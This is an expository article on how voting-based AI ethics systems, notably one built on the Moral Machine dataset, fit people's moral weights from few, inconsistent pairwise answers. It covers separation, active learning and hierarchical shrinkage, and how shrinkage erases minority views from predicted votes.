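# Predicting people's moral votes from few, self-selected and inconsistent answers

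## How a person's answers become a vote

Some automated decisions raise moral questions. In a kidney exchange, patients who would reject their own donor's kidney swap donors with each other, and algorithms already decide who receives which kidney. A self-driving car whose brakes fail may have to hit one person or another. One group of proposals would base such decisions on the moral judgments of ordinary people. Each person judges a few sample dilemmas, and a computer fits a model of that person's values to the answers. When a new case arises, the system counts each model's prediction as that person's vote.

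In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) suggested "letting our models of multiple people's moral values vote" as one option for programming a machine when people disagree about what is right. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a working version for self-driving cars. Researchers have applied related methods to kidney allocation and food donation.

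### The Moral Machine

The answers for the self-driving car system came from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at MIT opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works. In one of its dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes have suddenly failed. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against a "do not cross" signal. If it swerves, the man, woman and boy inside it die. The site asks what the car should do, and the visitor answers by clicking on a picture of one of the two outcomes. The visitor cannot answer "neither" or "it makes no difference". A question that shows two outcomes and asks which one should happen is called a pairwise comparison.

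A session consists of 13 such choices. Twelve of them probe six contrasts, two dilemmas for each: humans against pets, more characters against fewer, young against old, fit against less fit, women against men, and higher against lower social status. The thirteenth is entirely random. Each side has between one and five characters, from a cast of twenty:

- man, woman, pregnant woman, baby in a stroller, boy, girl, elderly man, elderly woman;
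- large man, large woman, male and female athlete, male and female executive, male and female doctor;
- homeless person, criminal, dog, cat.

The program that generates the dilemmas also varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is riding in the car, and whether the pedestrians have a green light, a red light or no light. Excluding the random dilemmas, there are about 26 million possibilities, so a visitor will almost never see the same one twice. Death is the only harm in the dilemmas, and it is certain. Awad and colleagues concede that this certainty is technologically unrealistic, since a real car would have to estimate who is in the road and who would survive, but say they needed it to keep the project tractable.

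### From answers to a decision

Noothigattu and colleagues first turned each pictured outcome into a list of numbers so that they could fit a model to it. They recorded 22 properties, or features, of each outcome: whether the group consists of passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and a count for each of the twenty character types. Adding the total number of characters made 23. If the counts refer to the people spared, swerving in the dilemma above has a 2 for elderly men, a 1 for elderly women, a total of 3, and entries for pedestrians and for an illegal crossing. Counting the dead instead would only flip the signs.

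This list omits whether the car swerves or stays, although the website varied it. The omission probably matters little on average, since Awad and colleagues found that visitors favored inaction by only 6 percentage points. But some people think that killing by acting is much worse than letting someone die, and a model with these features cannot represent that belief. Conitzer and colleagues had singled out this distinction as one a moral system might need to include.

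The system collects comparisons from voters, fits a model to each voter's comparisons, combines the models into one, and uses the combined model to decide new cases.

The model of a voter is a weight vector, written β, a list of numbers that gives how much each feature counts for that person. The value, or utility, of an outcome x is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight, which mathematicians write β·x. People do not always choose what their weights would predict, so the model adds random noise to the value of each outcome and assumes that the person picks whichever comes out higher. This is a random utility model. Here the noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with variance ½, and the probability that the person picks x over z comes to

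P(x over z) = Φ(β·(x − z)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the two outcomes have equal value, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 84%, and a gap of 2 gives 98%.

Fitting β means finding the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable. These weights maximize the sum of log Φ(β·(x − z)) over all the voter's comparisons, where x is the chosen outcome and z the rejected one. The sum is concave in β, so a search cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one, which makes it practical to repeat the fit for more than a million people.

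The third step replaces all the individual models with a single summary model, whose weights are the plain average over the N voters:

β̄ = (1/N) Σ βᵢ.

Noothigattu and colleagues average the voters' models into one summary in advance because a car in an emergency has only a fraction of a second, too little time to consult a million models. Ideally, they would have chosen the summary whose simulated ballots came closest to those of the voters, but they saw no straightforward way to compute it. They settled for matching the voters' average utilities, which the average weight vector does best.

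When a dilemma arrives, the system computes β̄·x for each available outcome and chooses the one with the highest value. It doesn't count any ballots at that point. Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots, but it has been proved that for ballots from this kind of model, the choice among the usual rules hardly matters.

The theorem concerns a very large number of noisy ballots generated from the summary model, each ranking the available options. It covers every voting rule that counts the ballots equally and is monotonic and neutral. A rule is monotonic if, when a winning option moves up on some ballots, that option still wins and no losing option becomes a winner. A rule is neutral if swapping two options' names on every ballot also swaps their results. Any such rule selects the option with the highest average score as a winner, possibly tied with others. Examples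 are plurality voting (most first places wins) and the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot.

The proof depends on the noise being the same for every option. If option a scores higher than option b, then any ranking with a above b is at least as likely as the same ranking with the two swapped. So there is no reason for an even-handed rule to elect b and reject a.

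The theorem applies only to ballots from the summary model, which has a single set of weights. A real electorate may contain blocs with opposed values, and then plurality and Borda can disagree about the voters' own ballots.

### Three voters, two features

In an invented example, outcomes have only two features: the number of lives spared, and whether the people spared were crossing legally (1 for yes, 0 for no). Voters A, B and C each answer twenty comparisons. In ten of them the outcomes differ only by one life, and in the other ten they differ only in legality. Because each comparison changes one feature by one unit, a voter's fitted weight on a feature is the number at which Φ equals the share of the ten relevant answers that favored the higher value. A spared the larger group 8 times out of 10, and Φ(0.84) is 0.8, so A's weight on lives is 0.84.

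Now the car must spare either two people crossing on red or one person crossing on green. The features are (2, 0) and (1, 1), and their difference is (1, −1). Each voter's score gap is therefore the weight on lives minus the weight on legality.

| Voter | Spared more lives | Spared legal crossers | Weights (lives, legality) | Score gap in favor of the two | Predicted chance of sparing the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
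| A | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.84, 0.52 | +0.32 | 62% |
| B | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.52, 0.25 | +0.27 | 61% |
| C | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.25, 1.28 | −1.03 | 15% |
| Summary model | | | 0.54, 0.69 | −0.15 | 44% |

The summary model spares the one person on the green light, although two of the three individual models would spare the two, and so would a majority vote among them. C answered the questions about legality very consistently, so the fit gave C a large weight on legality, which outweighs A's and B's smaller weights in the average. The weights can't show whether C cares more about the law than A and B care about numbers, or was only paying closer attention.

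If the three models produce noisy ballots instead of best guesses, the average chance of sparing the two is 46%, and the summary model's choice wins after all. Noothigattu and colleagues used this kind of vote to check their averaging step on the real data. They drew voters at random, drew a noisy ranking from each voter's model, applied the Borda count, and compared the winner with the summary model's choice in 3,000 test dilemmas. The results matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten, so averaging loses little compared with a full simulated vote. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows what the actual voters would have chosen in those dilemmas, so the test can't show whether the individual models were right.

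Averaging can still underrepresent minorities. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analyzed a population of two groups, with identical values within each group. The smaller group wins a smaller fraction of the cases on which the groups disagree than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as their values diverge. If the groups' weight vectors have equal length and point in exactly opposite directions, the average points in the majority's direction and the minority never wins.

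How much this matters depends on how far apart real voters are. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) measured the angles between the weight vectors of 137 voters in Moral Machine data and found an average of 21 degrees. If dilemmas were equally likely to point in any direction, two voters separated by that angle would agree on about 88% of them. The paper describes averaging as still the default for combining such models, but with voters this similar, all five methods it tested treated the voters almost equally well.

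That is less reassuring if the voters are countries. They are countries in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which also has 137 of them and fits one weight vector to each country's pooled answers. Pooling averages out disagreement among a country's people before anyone measures it. In the two other datasets that Baharav and colleagues used, the average angle was 57 degrees for the 404 voters on kidney allocation and 62 degrees for the 19 voters on food donation.

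### What the system was for

The dataset behind the 2017 system held 18,254,285 pairwise comparisons from 1,303,778 voters. The website kept running, and Awad and colleagues later reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

Noothigattu and colleagues meant the vote to apply only when every technical way of avoiding the crash has failed and the law does not settle the matter. They hoped that programmers would add ethical and legal principles over time and that the vote would fill the remaining gaps. In The Outline's *What would the average human do?* (October 2017), Ariel Procaccia, one of the designers, called the system a "proof of concept" and said it was not ready for deployment. When asked for some of its choices, Procaccia said it would kill one person rather than two, a criminal rather than a non-criminal, and a homeless person rather than someone with a home.

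The condition about the law may greatly restrict the fallback. Germany's 2017 guidelines for automated driving reject any distinction by personal features such as age, so a fallback that followed them would have to drop many of the twenty character counts before it scored anything. It would then be a different model from the one that was tested.

Even as a last resort, the vote depends on three inferences. The first is that a weight vector based on about fourteen answers, on average, can represent a person. The second is that the respondents can represent a public, although they are just the people who found the website and chose to take part. The third is an extrapolation from the dilemmas the site showed to dilemmas it did not show. Some new cases only recombine the same twenty characters. Others, such as a crash that would probably injure a cyclist and might kill a passenger, involve things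 that none of the 23 features covers.

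## Fitting one person's values to about fourteen answers

The 2017 system for self-driving cars fitted 23 weights to each voter from about 14 answers, roughly one session on the website. That is fewer than the "few dozen" comparisons per voter that Noothigattu and colleagues suggested when they described the method.

### More weights than answers

One of the 23 features is redundant because the total number of characters is the sum of the twenty character counts. Adding 1 to the weight on the total and subtracting 1 from each of the twenty character weights leaves every outcome's score unchanged. No number of answers could distinguish the original weights from the adjusted ones, but this does no harm because both sets give the same predictions for every new case. That leaves 22 independent directions in which answers could reveal a person's values.

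The model's probability that a visitor picks outcome x over outcome z depends on the weights β only through the score gap, β·(x − z), so each answer gives information about β in only one direction, x − z. Fourteen such directions span at most 14 of the 22 dimensions. In the remaining eight or more, the weights could take any value without changing the probability of any answer.

This can decide a vote. In an invented example, each outcome has three features: how many people are spared, whether they were crossing legally, and how many of them are children. A visitor answers two questions.

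- Three adults are crossing on red and one adult is crossing on green. The visitor spares the three, and the difference vector is (2, −1, 0).
- A child is crossing on green and an adult is crossing on red. The visitor spares the child, and the difference vector is (0, 1, 1).

The second answer could come from someone who cares about the law or from someone who cares about children. In the new case, a child crosses on red and an adult crosses on green, and the difference vector is (0, −1, 1).

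| Weights (people, legality, children) | Score gap, first answer | Score gap, second answer | Score gap in favor of the child, new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 1.11, 0.22, 0.78 | 2 | 1 | +0.56 |

All three weight vectors give the visitor's two answers the same joint probability, 82%, so those answers don't favor any of the three. But on the new case, the first vector gives an 84% probability that the visitor spares the adult, and the second gives the same probability for the child.

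The fitting software still returns a weight vector. Many programs subtract a penalty for the length of β, which favors short vectors. The third row is the shortest vector that produces gaps of 2 and 1, and it predicts a vote to spare the child. A stronger or weaker penalty would change the gaps, but not the predicted vote in this example. The visitor never had to choose between children and the law, so that prediction comes from the penalty.

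One visitor's answers on the Moral Machine can easily fail to separate the effects of different features. A visitor gets only two dilemmas on each of the six contrasts, and the traffic signals and the position of the passengers also vary. Someone might see a doctor only once, in a group that was also larger and crossing legally, so a vote to save that group wouldn't show which feature mattered. A hierarchical model would use other people's answers, instead of a penalty, to decide how much weight to give each feature.

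### A perfect fit with no finite solution

With so few answers, the fit can also be too good. Suppose that the fourteen difference vectors are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Write them, chosen outcome minus rejected outcome, as the rows of a matrix D. Because the rows are independent, the equation

Dβ = (1, 1, …, 1)

has a solution. That β gives the chosen outcome a lead of 1 in every question, so it reproduces all fourteen answers.

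This argument holds whatever the answers were, because reversing an answer only flips the sign of one row and leaves the rows independent. The model would also perfectly fit the answers of a visitor who tossed a coin for every dilemma, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it has captured anyone's values.

It also breaks the fitting procedure. With a lead of 1 in every question, the model gives each answer a probability of 84% and all fourteen together a probability of 9%. Doubling β raises the joint probability to 72%, and tripling it raises it to 98%. Each further increase raises the probability slightly without reaching 100%, so no finite weights make the answers most probable, and maximum likelihood has no solution. The log-likelihood is still concave, but concavity doesn't guarantee that a maximum exists.

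Statisticians call this separation. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) reviews the exact condition for a finite solution to exist, which is that every nonzero weight vector gets at least one answer wrong. The paper states this condition for logistic regression, which replaces Φ with a similar S-shaped curve, and notes that it also holds with Φ.

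They also describe an older result by Thomas Cover about answers that are pure coin tosses. When there are many answers and many features, separation is almost certain with fewer than two answers per feature and very unlikely with more. For 22 directions, the threshold is about 44 answers, or more than three full sessions. Candès and Sur proved that the threshold is higher when the answers depend on the features, and rises as the dependence gets stronger. People with clear and consistent values therefore need to answer more questions before their weights have a finite estimate. The theorem assumes features that follow a bell curve, but the Moral Machine's features are small whole numbers, so 44 is only a rough guide.

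When there is no finite solution, the reported weights depend on how the software searches and when it stops. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) analyzed gradient descent, a standard method that improves the weights in small steps. On separable data, the length of the weight vector grows without limit. In the logistic case it grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a million steps give a vector about twice as long as a thousand steps. Its direction very slowly approaches that of the shortest vector that gives every chosen outcome a lead of at least 1. Other algorithms can settle on a different direction. A penalty stops the growth, but the length then depends on how strong a penalty the analyst chose.

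The length of β doesn't affect which option a voter is predicted to choose, because doubling β doubles every score gap and reverses none. Length matters when the system averages the voters' weights. Suppose two voters each answer fourteen questions in which the outcomes differ by one unit of one feature. The first favors the higher value 13 times and gets a weight of 1.47. The second favors it all 14 times and gets a weight as large as the software allows, which might be 3 or 10. In a plain average, the second voter has several times the influence of the first, and one mistaken click could account for the difference.

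Feffer and colleagues avoided this problem in their analysis of averaging by assuming that every reported vector has length 1. A designer could rescale the fitted vectors in the same way, but then a voter with strong, consistent views would count the same as one whose answers were nearly random. Rescaling also doesn't change the direction of each vector, including the part of it that the answers never determined.

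### How many answers would be enough

A defender of the system could reply that a vote needs only correct predictions, not the true weights. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows that predicting answers and recovering weights are different problems when questions are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. If people answer without noise, the number of answers needed to predict further answers well grows only in proportion to the number of features.

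It can be impossible to recover a person's weights, however many questions they answer. In the paper's example, each question has one outcome that is better on every feature. If nobody gives a feature negative weight, everyone answers alike. A model can then predict every answer without recovering anyone's weights.

This guarantee is a point in favor of sparse data, but its benefit to the 2017 system is limited. It covers only new questions that resemble the old ones. Also, the summary model averages the voters' weights, so an error in one voter's weights can shift the average even if it never affected that voter's predictions on familiar questions.

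Noise makes prediction harder too. If the questions include very close calls, the required number of answers can grow exponentially as the tolerated error shrinks. Ge and colleagues show that this number stays manageable for better-behaved distributions of questions. They also point out that noise can be informative if its form is known. If a person picks the larger group 8 times out of 10, that frequency indicates the size of the score gap, which a noiseless answer would not. But measuring the frequency requires asking the same question repeatedly, and a Moral Machine visitor answers fourteen different questions once each.

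Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning step on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. They measured how often the fitted models led to the same winner as the true weights.

| Number of features | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 20 | 74.6% | 88.2% |

The real data are closest to the lower row, with 22 directions instead of 20, but they have fewer than half as many answers per voter as the left-hand column. Even with 20 features and 30 comparisons, about one winner in four was wrong. In the food-donation project, by contrast, some voters answered up to 100 questions. Some newer work instead fits language models to 20 answers per person.

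Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) also used the Moral Machine data in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, but they judged that individual models would have low accuracy with only 13 comparisons per respondent. They instead fitted one model to each of the 197 countries for which they had more than 100 responses. Each model is based on far more data, but it represents a country rather than a person.

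The 98.2% agreement between the summary model and the simulated ballots does not contradict any of this, since both came from the same fitted models.

If a thousand visitors all gave the two answers in the example above and the software used a length penalty, every fitted model would favor the child on red, and so would their average. A large simulated vote would nearly always agree with the summary, even if all thousand visitors would have spared the adult.

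One could test the individual models directly by holding back one answer from each voter, fitting the model to the other thirteen, and counting how often it predicts the missing answer. With more than a million voters, this would measure average accuracy very precisely, but only for dilemmas like those on the website.

### Choosing the questions

The Moral Machine generated its dilemmas without regard to the visitor's earlier answers. In active learning, a program uses the earlier answers to choose each new question. Ge and colleagues give a version that resembles a binary search. The program keeps track of the weights that are still possible and asks a question that splits their range roughly in half along one dimension. It then discards the half that the answer rules out and repeats this, one dimension after another. If answers are noisy, it asks the same question many times and uses the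 majority answer.

This is much more efficient than asking random questions, but fourteen answers are still very few. Fourteen choices between two options can sort people into at most 2¹⁴, or 16,384, types. Since the length of a person's value vector doesn't affect their choices, 22 directions leave 21 quantities to find. Halving the range of each once takes at least 21 answers, and narrowing each to an eighth takes at least 63.

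Active learning also relies on the earlier answers being right. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when they are not. The researchers simulated people who answered up to 50 comparisons, fitted a linear model to the answers, and measured how well it predicted 1,000 other comparisons. One active method selected the comparison that the current model rated closest to a tie. The other, a Bayesian method, maintained a probability distribution over possible preferences and selected the comparison expected to reduce uncertainty most. Both methods led to better predictions than random questions did, as long as the simulated people had fixed linear preferences and answered without noise.

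Keswani and colleagues then changed the simulated people's preferences partway through. With five features, the Bayesian method often recovered and again did better than random questioning. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 answers, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse. The active methods had chosen their questions to refine an estimate that was now out of date, whereas random questions don't depend on earlier answers. The researchers suggest discarding the first few answers or giving recent ones more weight. That requires knowing in advance that preferences will shift, and it uses up answers that were already scarce.

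The advantage also shrank or vanished when the fitted model had the wrong form, because simulated people either followed if-then rules, such as favoring any patient over 50 regardless of exact age, or used information that the model lacked. The Bayesian method kept its advantage even under large noise when the noise was added after the person had valued both options, as in the random utility model. But active learning gave almost no benefit when the weights themselves varied from one question to the next. A designer would therefore have to know why people's answers vary, as well as how much, before relying on active learning.

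Evidence from real people is more encouraging. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, asked 193 online workers to compare policies for giving scarce critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients. The researchers described each of the 25 policies by 16 features, such as the life-years saved and the chance of survival in each age group. Every participant answered one block of ten questions chosen by an active method and another block of ten chosen at random. The order of the blocks varied, and participants did unrelated puzzles in between. The researchers then computed a recommended policy from each block.

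The active method aims for a recommendation with a high worst-case utility. This is the recommendation's value to the participant under the least favorable weights that their answers still allow. It averaged 0.60 with the active questions and 0.52 with the random ones. The gain is not very surprising, because the method is designed to raise worst-case utility. It also depends on the model being right.

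The last question was a better test because it asked participants to choose between the two recommendations. Of the 155 who had a preference, 94 chose the policy from the active questions and 61 (about two in five) chose the policy from the random ones. The other 38 were indifferent, in some cases because the two policies were identical. So the active questions helped, but finding one good policy among 25 is much easier than predicting a person's answer to any dilemma.

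The most informative question is often a close call, and people's answers to close calls are the least reliable. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a method that looks for informative questions that people can still answer with confidence. Its tests used simulated preferences, text summaries and robot tuning, so how well it would work on moral dilemmas is an open question.

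Another option is to let people say that they can't decide. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) found in simulations that such reports can considerably reduce the number of questions needed. If people are forced to choose, we can't tell someone who is torn between saving a parent and saving a thousand strangers, and cares a great deal about both, from someone who is indifferent between two outcomes and may care about neither.

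Learning a population's average weights takes far fewer answers per person than learning each person's own weights. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) proved that one comparison per voter can be enough. In their model, each voter has a weight vector θ of length 1 and answers one question, whose difference vector q is equally likely to point in any direction. The voter says yes if θ·q is positive. For voters with the same θ, the vectors q that get a yes all have a positive component along θ, and their components perpendicular to θ cancel out on average, so their sum points along θ. Over the whole population, the sum points along the average of everyone's θ.

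One answer per voter isn't enough to measure how much people disagree. For example, if half the population has weights θ and the other half has exactly opposite weights, every question splits the voters evenly, whatever θ is. Two comparisons per voter are enough in principle to recover the full distribution of views, given enough voters. The proof requires questions that cover all directions, but the Moral Machine concentrated its questions on six contrasts. Even where the method works, it recovers only how many people hold each view, so any particular voter's view remains unknown.

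## Filling the gaps with other people's answers

A Moral Machine visitor's own answers leave much of their weight vector undetermined, but more than a million other people answered the same kinds of questions. A hierarchical model treats each person's weights as a draw from a distribution that describes a group, estimates that distribution from everyone's answers, and uses it to guess the weights that the person's own answers don't determine.

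### How the model works

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, built a hierarchical model for the Moral Machine's dilemmas. The model first translates characters into more abstract features. If θ lists the characters in an outcome, the features are λ = Aθ, where A is a table of zeros and ones that records which character has which feature. An elderly woman, for example, counts as female, old and human. An answer about an elderly woman also gives information about elderly men, because the same weight on old age applies to both. The 2017 voting system used separate weights for elderly women and elderly men.

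Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, later simulated the same kind of decision with 18 such features. One is whether the car intervenes by swerving, which the 2017 system left out. But 18 weights are more than the 13 answers in a session, so abstraction alone doesn't solve the problem of too few answers.

The value of an outcome is again a weighted sum of its features, w·λ. The choice rule is logistic:

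P(x over z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of x − value of z)).

A gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the better outcome, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The new part is the assumption about where a person's weights come from:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_group, Σ_group).

Here w_group is the group's average weight vector. Σ_group is a covariance matrix, a table that records how much each weight varies from person to person and how each pair of weights varies together. If the group's distribution is known, the best estimate of one person's weights maximizes

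(log-probability of the person's answers) − ½ (w − w_group)ᵀ Σ_group⁻¹ (w − w_group).

The second term is a penalty that keeps the weights finite, as a penalty on length does, but it pulls them toward the group average instead of toward zero. The pull is strongest for weights where the group's members agree most.

The model can use the covariances to estimate a person's weight on pregnant women from their answers about babies. Wiedeman and colleagues note that people's weights on the two are correlated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both weights have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 in the group, and that their covariance is 0.6. A visitor's answers put the weight on babies at 2, but the visitor never saw a pregnant woman. The model's estimate for pregnant women is then 1 + 0.6 × (2 − 1) = 1.6, with a variance of 0.64, compared with 1 for someone we know nothing about. The 0.6 comes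 from other people's answers, so a visitor who cares about babies because they have the longest lives ahead of them, and who has no special view about pregnancy, would get the same 1.6.

### How much the group contributes

Kim and colleagues sampled 10,000 respondents, fitted the model to eight answers from each, and used it to predict five others. They compared the model with three benchmarks and varied the size of the group from 4 to 128 people. A model fitted to one person's answers alone gains nothing when more people join, so any improvement in larger groups has to come from the other members' answers. They concluded that a limited number of answers was enough to give a useful description of both a person's values and the group's.

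A good score on the five held-out answers doesn't show that the model has learned much about the individual. If most people in a group agree, predicting the group's usual answer will also score well. Wiedeman and colleagues could separate the two contributions because they simulated their respondents and so knew everyone's true weights. They gave each simulated person thirteen dilemmas and compared three ways of predicting the answers:

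- an individual fit, which used only the person's own eight answers;
- a hierarchical model, which used those answers and the group's true average and covariances;
- a neural network trained on up to 2,000 other people, which used none of the person's answers.

The hierarchical model beat the individual fit in every test, so knowing the group helped. But when the group's values followed a skewed distribution instead of a bell curve, the neural network, which made the same prediction for everyone on a given dilemma, beat the hierarchical model. Adjusting the network to each person's eight answers made no significant difference.

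The setup partly caused this, because the hierarchical model wrongly assumed a bell curve. The researchers also expect personal answers to matter more in groups whose members differ more. But the result is a problem for anyone who defends a predicted vote by its accuracy, because the most accurate prediction may use none of the voter's own answers.

Pooling also helps outside moral dilemmas. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) compared methods of learning which texts each user prefers. The methods that shared information among users improved on separate models for each user by up to 6%. The paper argues for reporting accuracy user by user, because an average can hide how accurate a method is for people in the minority. In one of its datasets, one of the eight simulated users agreed with the majority's choice only 33% of the time.

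### What happens to a dissenter

For a single weight, the pull toward the group has a simple formula. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, give it in a review of how economists estimate such things as the effect of each school on test scores. The improved estimate is

λ × (own estimate) + (1 − λ) × (group mean),

where λ now stands for a number between 0 and 1:

λ = (variance between people) / (variance between people + error variance of the own estimate).

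This pull is called shrinkage. λ is close to 1 when a person's own estimate is precise, so the group hardly matters, and close to 0 when the estimate is noisy. The formula is exact if both the weights and the errors follow bell curves, which is only roughly true of weights fitted to a few yes-or-no answers.

Suppose that the weight in question is on sparing the young over the old. The group's mean is +1 and the variance between people is 1. One person's answers favor the old and give an estimate of −1, but with so few answers the error variance is 4. Then λ is 1/5, and the shrunken estimate is

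0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × (+1) = +0.6.

This person mostly chose to spare the old, but the system predicts a vote to spare the young. For it to predict a vote to spare the old, the person's estimate would have to be below −4, or the error variance below 1. Error variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers, so if the estimate stayed at −1, the person would have to answer more than four times as many questions.

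The prediction is still sensible. If the assumptions about the group are right, about 75% of the people whose own estimate is −1 actually favor the young, and their few answers pointed the other way by chance. Predicting from those answers alone would therefore be wrong for most of these people.

The drawback appears when the whole group votes. With the same numbers, 16% of its members truly favor the old. The two methods give the following results on a dilemma that differs only in this feature.

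| | Own answers only | Shrunk toward the group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, everyone | 70% | 84% |
| Correct predictions, people who favor the young | 72% | 99% |
| Correct predictions, people who favor the old | 60% | 5% |
| Share predicted to favor the old (true share 16%) | 33% | 1% |

Shrinkage raises overall accuracy by 14 percentage points but nearly eliminates the minority from the predictions. A system that ignored people's answers and predicted that everyone favors the young would also be right 84% of the time.

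Economists usually judge shrinkage by its average squared error, and by that measure it does very well. In this example the error falls from 4 to 0.8. For elementary schools in a North Carolina district, Hull and Kolesár estimate a reduction of 24%, and for its middle schools 55%. They also prove exactly which individuals lose. Shrinkage increases a person's expected squared error only if the person's true value lies more than

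√(2 + error variance / variance between people)

standard deviations from the group's mean. Here that is √6, or about 2.45, so only people with a true weight below −1.45 or above 3.45 are worse off.

That limit is too wide for predicting votes. For someone with a true weight of −1, which is within the limit, shrinkage cuts the expected squared error from 4 to 2.72, but it also cuts the chance of predicting the person's vote correctly from 69% to 7%. The predicted vote depends on which side of zero the estimate falls, and shrinkage can move an estimate to the wrong side even while bringing it closer to the true weight.

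Hull and Kolesár's guarantee of lower average error holds if unusual cases are not measured with more noise than ordinary ones, or if there are no extreme cases. If people with unusual values gave up sooner and answered fewer questions, the system would pull its estimates for them hardest toward a group they don't resemble.

A designer could replace the bell curve with a distribution that has heavier tails, so that the model moves extreme estimates less. This would help a person whose answers were very unusual, but it would do little for the person in the example, because noise this large often produces an estimate of −1 for someone who agrees with the group.

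The choice of group also affects the prediction. Kim and colleagues group people by culture, each with its own average, but a designer could group them by age or religion instead. If the person in the example gave the same answers but belonged to a group with a mean of −0.5 and the same variance, the shrunken estimate would be −0.6 and the predicted vote would go to the old.

### Whether the prediction is still the person's vote

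Medical ethicists have debated a similar question about patients who can no longer make decisions. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a predictor that would use surveys to infer a patient's likely treatment choice from traits such as age and religion. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction would not respect the patient as an individual, because it would not be based on the patient's own values. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a version built from information about the particular patient. They cite an early prototype that was right up to 70.6% of the time, about as often as the relatives who usually have to guess.

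A hierarchical model falls between the two proposals, and λ roughly measures where. In the example, the person's own answers get 20% of the weight and the group's mean gets 80%. For a feature the person was never asked about, the estimate is the group's mean, adjusted only by using the covariances and the person's other answers.

More personal data would not satisfy every critic. In *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Funer and Hempeler (2026) rank a patient's documented wishes above any prediction, partly because they are better evidence of what the patient wanted. Documenting a wish is also an act of self-determination, which even an accurate prediction can't be. Funer and Hempeler take this second point from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who called advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary."

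Voting seems an even clearer case of this, since people ordinarily think of a vote as something a person does. A Moral Machine visitor acted by choosing an outcome in each of thirteen hypothetical dilemmas. On Funer and Hempeler's view, the system has only evidence about what the visitor would choose in a fourteenth, which the visitor never answered.

The best defence of predicted votes is that nobody can hold a real vote in the second before a crash, so the alternative is no vote. This is a fair point about emergencies, but it is weaker for kidney allocation, where there is time to ask people about the rules in advance. Earp and colleagues mention a proposal in which a program drafts a patient's advance directive from its predictions, and the patient approves or edits it while still able to. A voting system could likewise show people their predicted votes on a range of cases and let them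 make corrections. Dissenters could then object, and each correction would also be a very informative answer.

Shrunken estimates are a poor basis for vote totals, even if the result is presented as an estimate of public opinion rather than as individual votes. Individual ballots could then be wrong, but the totals would still have to be right. Hull and Kolesár point out that raw estimates overstate how much individuals differ and shrunken ones understate it. For the elementary schools they studied, the standard deviation of the estimates was 0.121 before shrinkage and 0.097 after it, while they estimated the true figure at 0.109. They advise estimating the spread directly.

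The table shows the same thing in votes. The predicted share of dissenters is 33% before shrinkage and 1% after it, while the true share is 16%. A system could do better by splitting each ballot according to the model's uncertainty, so that the person in the example counted as 0.75 of a vote for the young and 0.25 for the old. If the model of the group is right, these fractions add up to the true 16% on average. The system would then have a fair estimate of the group's opinion, but people would not recognize their own ballots.

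In real elections, too, a model can predict most individual votes correctly and still distort the totals. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) tested language models that imitated voters in three elections. The models got about 85% of individual votes right, but the predicted vote shares of some groups were off by 10 points or more.

### One model per country

Some researchers go further and fit a single weight vector to everyone in a country, which sets λ to 0 in the shrinkage formula for every resident. Chandak and colleagues used such models for 197 countries. They cite an earlier finding that grouping Moral Machine respondents by country raised accuracy, and suggest that cultural similarity may be the reason. The larger amount of data would probably raise accuracy somewhat even without cultural similarity.

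*Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, the September 2026 study with 137 countries as voters, finds the 24 weights for each country that make its pooled answers most probable under the logistic choice rule. It drops countries with fewer than 1,000 complete dilemmas, and countries whose fitted model reproduces less than half of the answers it was fitted to. Each remaining country votes for whichever outcome its weights score higher, however small the gap.

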